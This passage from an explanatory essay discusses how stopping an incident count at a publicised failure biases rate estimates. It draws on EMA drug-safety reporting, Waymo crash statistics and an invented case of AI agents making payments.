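This gives readers the trigger event, the assumed rule, the incident class, the exposure, the estimates with and without the trigger, the intervals and the recording assumption. It takes about 150 words, so lack of space is not a good reason to omit any of it. If the company did publish a severity estimate, it should add the results for several thresholds.

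Drug companies already have to supply some of these details in the regular safety reports they send to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026) says that when companies evaluate a signal, meaning evidence of a possible new risk, they should give its "source or trigger". They should also explain how they estimated the number of patients exposed, and justify any discrepancy with the exposure in an earlier report. An AI company that changed its definition of an agent-hour between two reports could follow the same rule.

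The definition of the incident class should state what counts as one incident. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed car per 100 miles. The US had 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles in 2022. A robotaxi company that compares its rate of crashed cars with the national rate of crashes will look worse than it is. The same question arises when a buyer's AI agent and a seller's AI agent both contribute to a bad payment.

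Exposure figures often come from records kept for other reasons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against using evidence collected for one purpose to support a stronger claim than it justifies. It cites the RAVE checklist, which recommends that studies of automated driving match crashes with exposure and allow for place, road type and operating conditions. In the invented case, server logs kept for billing might include hours when the agents had no permission to make payments. If half the logged hours were like that, excluding them would double both rates.

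The two sides of a comparison can need different assumptions about how many incidents go unrecorded. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, whereas US drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human figures upwards. Waymo states that it makes no such adjustment for crashes that deploy an airbag, because no estimate of their underreporting exists. Comparisons between AI companies need similar care. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that news-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A small company may therefore have few recorded incidents because it gets less press.

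The choice between incidents per hour and hours per incident affects how large a change looks to readers. In an example that Waymo takes from the RAVE checklist, one automated car drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against 250,000. Both drive 250,000 more miles per crash than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer. The checklist therefore recommends reporting crashes per mile. An interval for either measure converts exactly to an interval for the other, so a report can give the rate and let readers invert its limits to get hours per incident.

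### Fixed dates and triggers named in advance

A company can avoid most of the timing problem by choosing its dates before it knows what will happen. EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* describes a standard cycle in which companies report on a medicine every six months at first, then yearly, then every three years, though EMA sets a different cycle for many substances. Each report has a data lock point, the date on which its data end. If something serious happens after that date, the company describes it in a separate section for late-breaking information, and the period that the report covers stays the same.

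Events can still affect the schedule. Authorities can demand an extra report at any time, and EMA revises the list of dates every month, partly in response to new safety information. Changes normally take effect six months after publication, so recent events can't easily move the next cut-off. Readers should know that an extra report following a failure is still a triggered analysis.

Waymo plans to time its analysis of deaths in a similar way. It doesn't yet publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It says it will evaluate an outcome once calculations made beforehand indicate it has enough data. Mileage would then determine the timing, not a death as with Tesla's Autopilot in 2016. Waymo knows about its own crashes long before outsiders see the analysis, so it could make the promise easier to check by announcing the target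 mileage.

Fixed dates work only if the company also publishes when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the true rate of losses above $10 million in the invented case is 0.01 per million agent-hours, and the company estimates it from each successive 40 million agent-hours. If it publishes only the reports that contain such a loss, the published estimates will average 0.03, three times the true rate.

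Even if estimates are made on a regular schedule, they will jump after a large event, as they did for the river Lune. But readers of a regular series can judge how unusual the jump is by comparing it with earlier estimates, as long as the old versions remain available. Waymo, for example, publishes release notes that link to its historical data and explain changes of method.

If the schedule was in place before a failure and the company sticks to it, no correction for a stopping rule is needed. Otherwise, the data up to the failure still need that correction, as in the Jodhpur temperature series.

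Organisations that can't wait for a fixed date can instead list in advance the events that would trigger an estimate. In *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, Miralles and Davison describe the ideal as a list, written beforehand, of circumstances exceptional enough to justify a study, but they accept that this is often impossible, too slow or too restrictive. A short list with numerical thresholds would still help an AI company. It could include any death, any loss above $10 million and any break-in to another organisation's systems.

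Naming a trigger lets the analyst know which threshold to use in the correction, but the bias remains because the record still ends on a failure. In the invented case, the written policy is the only reason to prefer 0.2% to 3.7% or 0.0008%. But the listed triggers have to match what the company does. If executives also order an analysis after a $6 million loss that embarrasses an important customer, the real threshold is lower than the written one, at least for that customer.

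### Acting before the estimate is ready

People may get hurt while the analyst waits for a fixed date. The European system for medicines deals with this by keeping urgent action separate from periodic evaluation. According to EMA, a member state can suspend a medicine on its territory if public health requires it, until the authorities reach a definitive decision. The state must explain why to the European Commission, EMA and the other member states by the next working day. It doesn't need a precise estimate of how often the harm occurs to do this.

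The separation isn't complete, because a frequency can be the reason for alarm. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines an "emerging safety issue" as one that needs urgent attention because of its potential effect on patients or public health. One of its examples is an unexpectedly high rate of fatal reactions in a study. In such a case, a rough rate is enough to raise the alarm, and a better estimate can follow.

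The invented company could use its wide interval in the same way. Suppose it is considering whether to pause the agents' payments, and that every loss above $10 million would cost $40 million. The agents work about 110,000 hours a day, so such losses would cost an average of about $2,800 a day at the lower limit of the interval and about $400,000 a day at the upper limit. If the pause costs $1,000 a day, it is worthwhile anywhere in the interval. If it costs $1 million a day, these losses alone don't justify it. The decision depends on a better estimate only if the pause costs between about $2,800 and $400,000 a day.

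A past rate can also be the wrong guide on the day after a failure. If the $40 million loss came from a fault that the company hasn't fixed, it could cause another loss tomorrow, and a year of mostly quiet operation is weak evidence about that risk. The company should pause the affected payments, find the fault and then decide what to restart. If someone needs a number in the meantime, the analyst can give the failure-ended interval, label it provisional and replace it on the next scheduled date.

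The main harm from waiting is therefore a late estimate, as long as somebody has the authority to act without one. If a company's rules allow a pause only when an estimated rate passes some limit, the objection is valid, and the company should change the rules.

### Signs that a published figure has this bias

Readers often get a figure without any of this information. The signs below are good reasons to ask why the count ended when it did, though they don't prove the figure is wrong.

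- The record ends on the day of a publicised failure, or the figure first appears in a statement about one.
- Leaving out the latest incident changes the rate substantially.
- The last value is much larger than the rest. Miralles and Davison treat an unusual final value as a possible sign of timing bias.
- The organisation had the data to publish the same figure in quieter periods but never did.
- The incident class repeats details from the news story, such as the product and the victim's age, without a reason that would have applied before the incident.
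- Someone gives a return period for the failure itself, such as "once in a century", with no interval.
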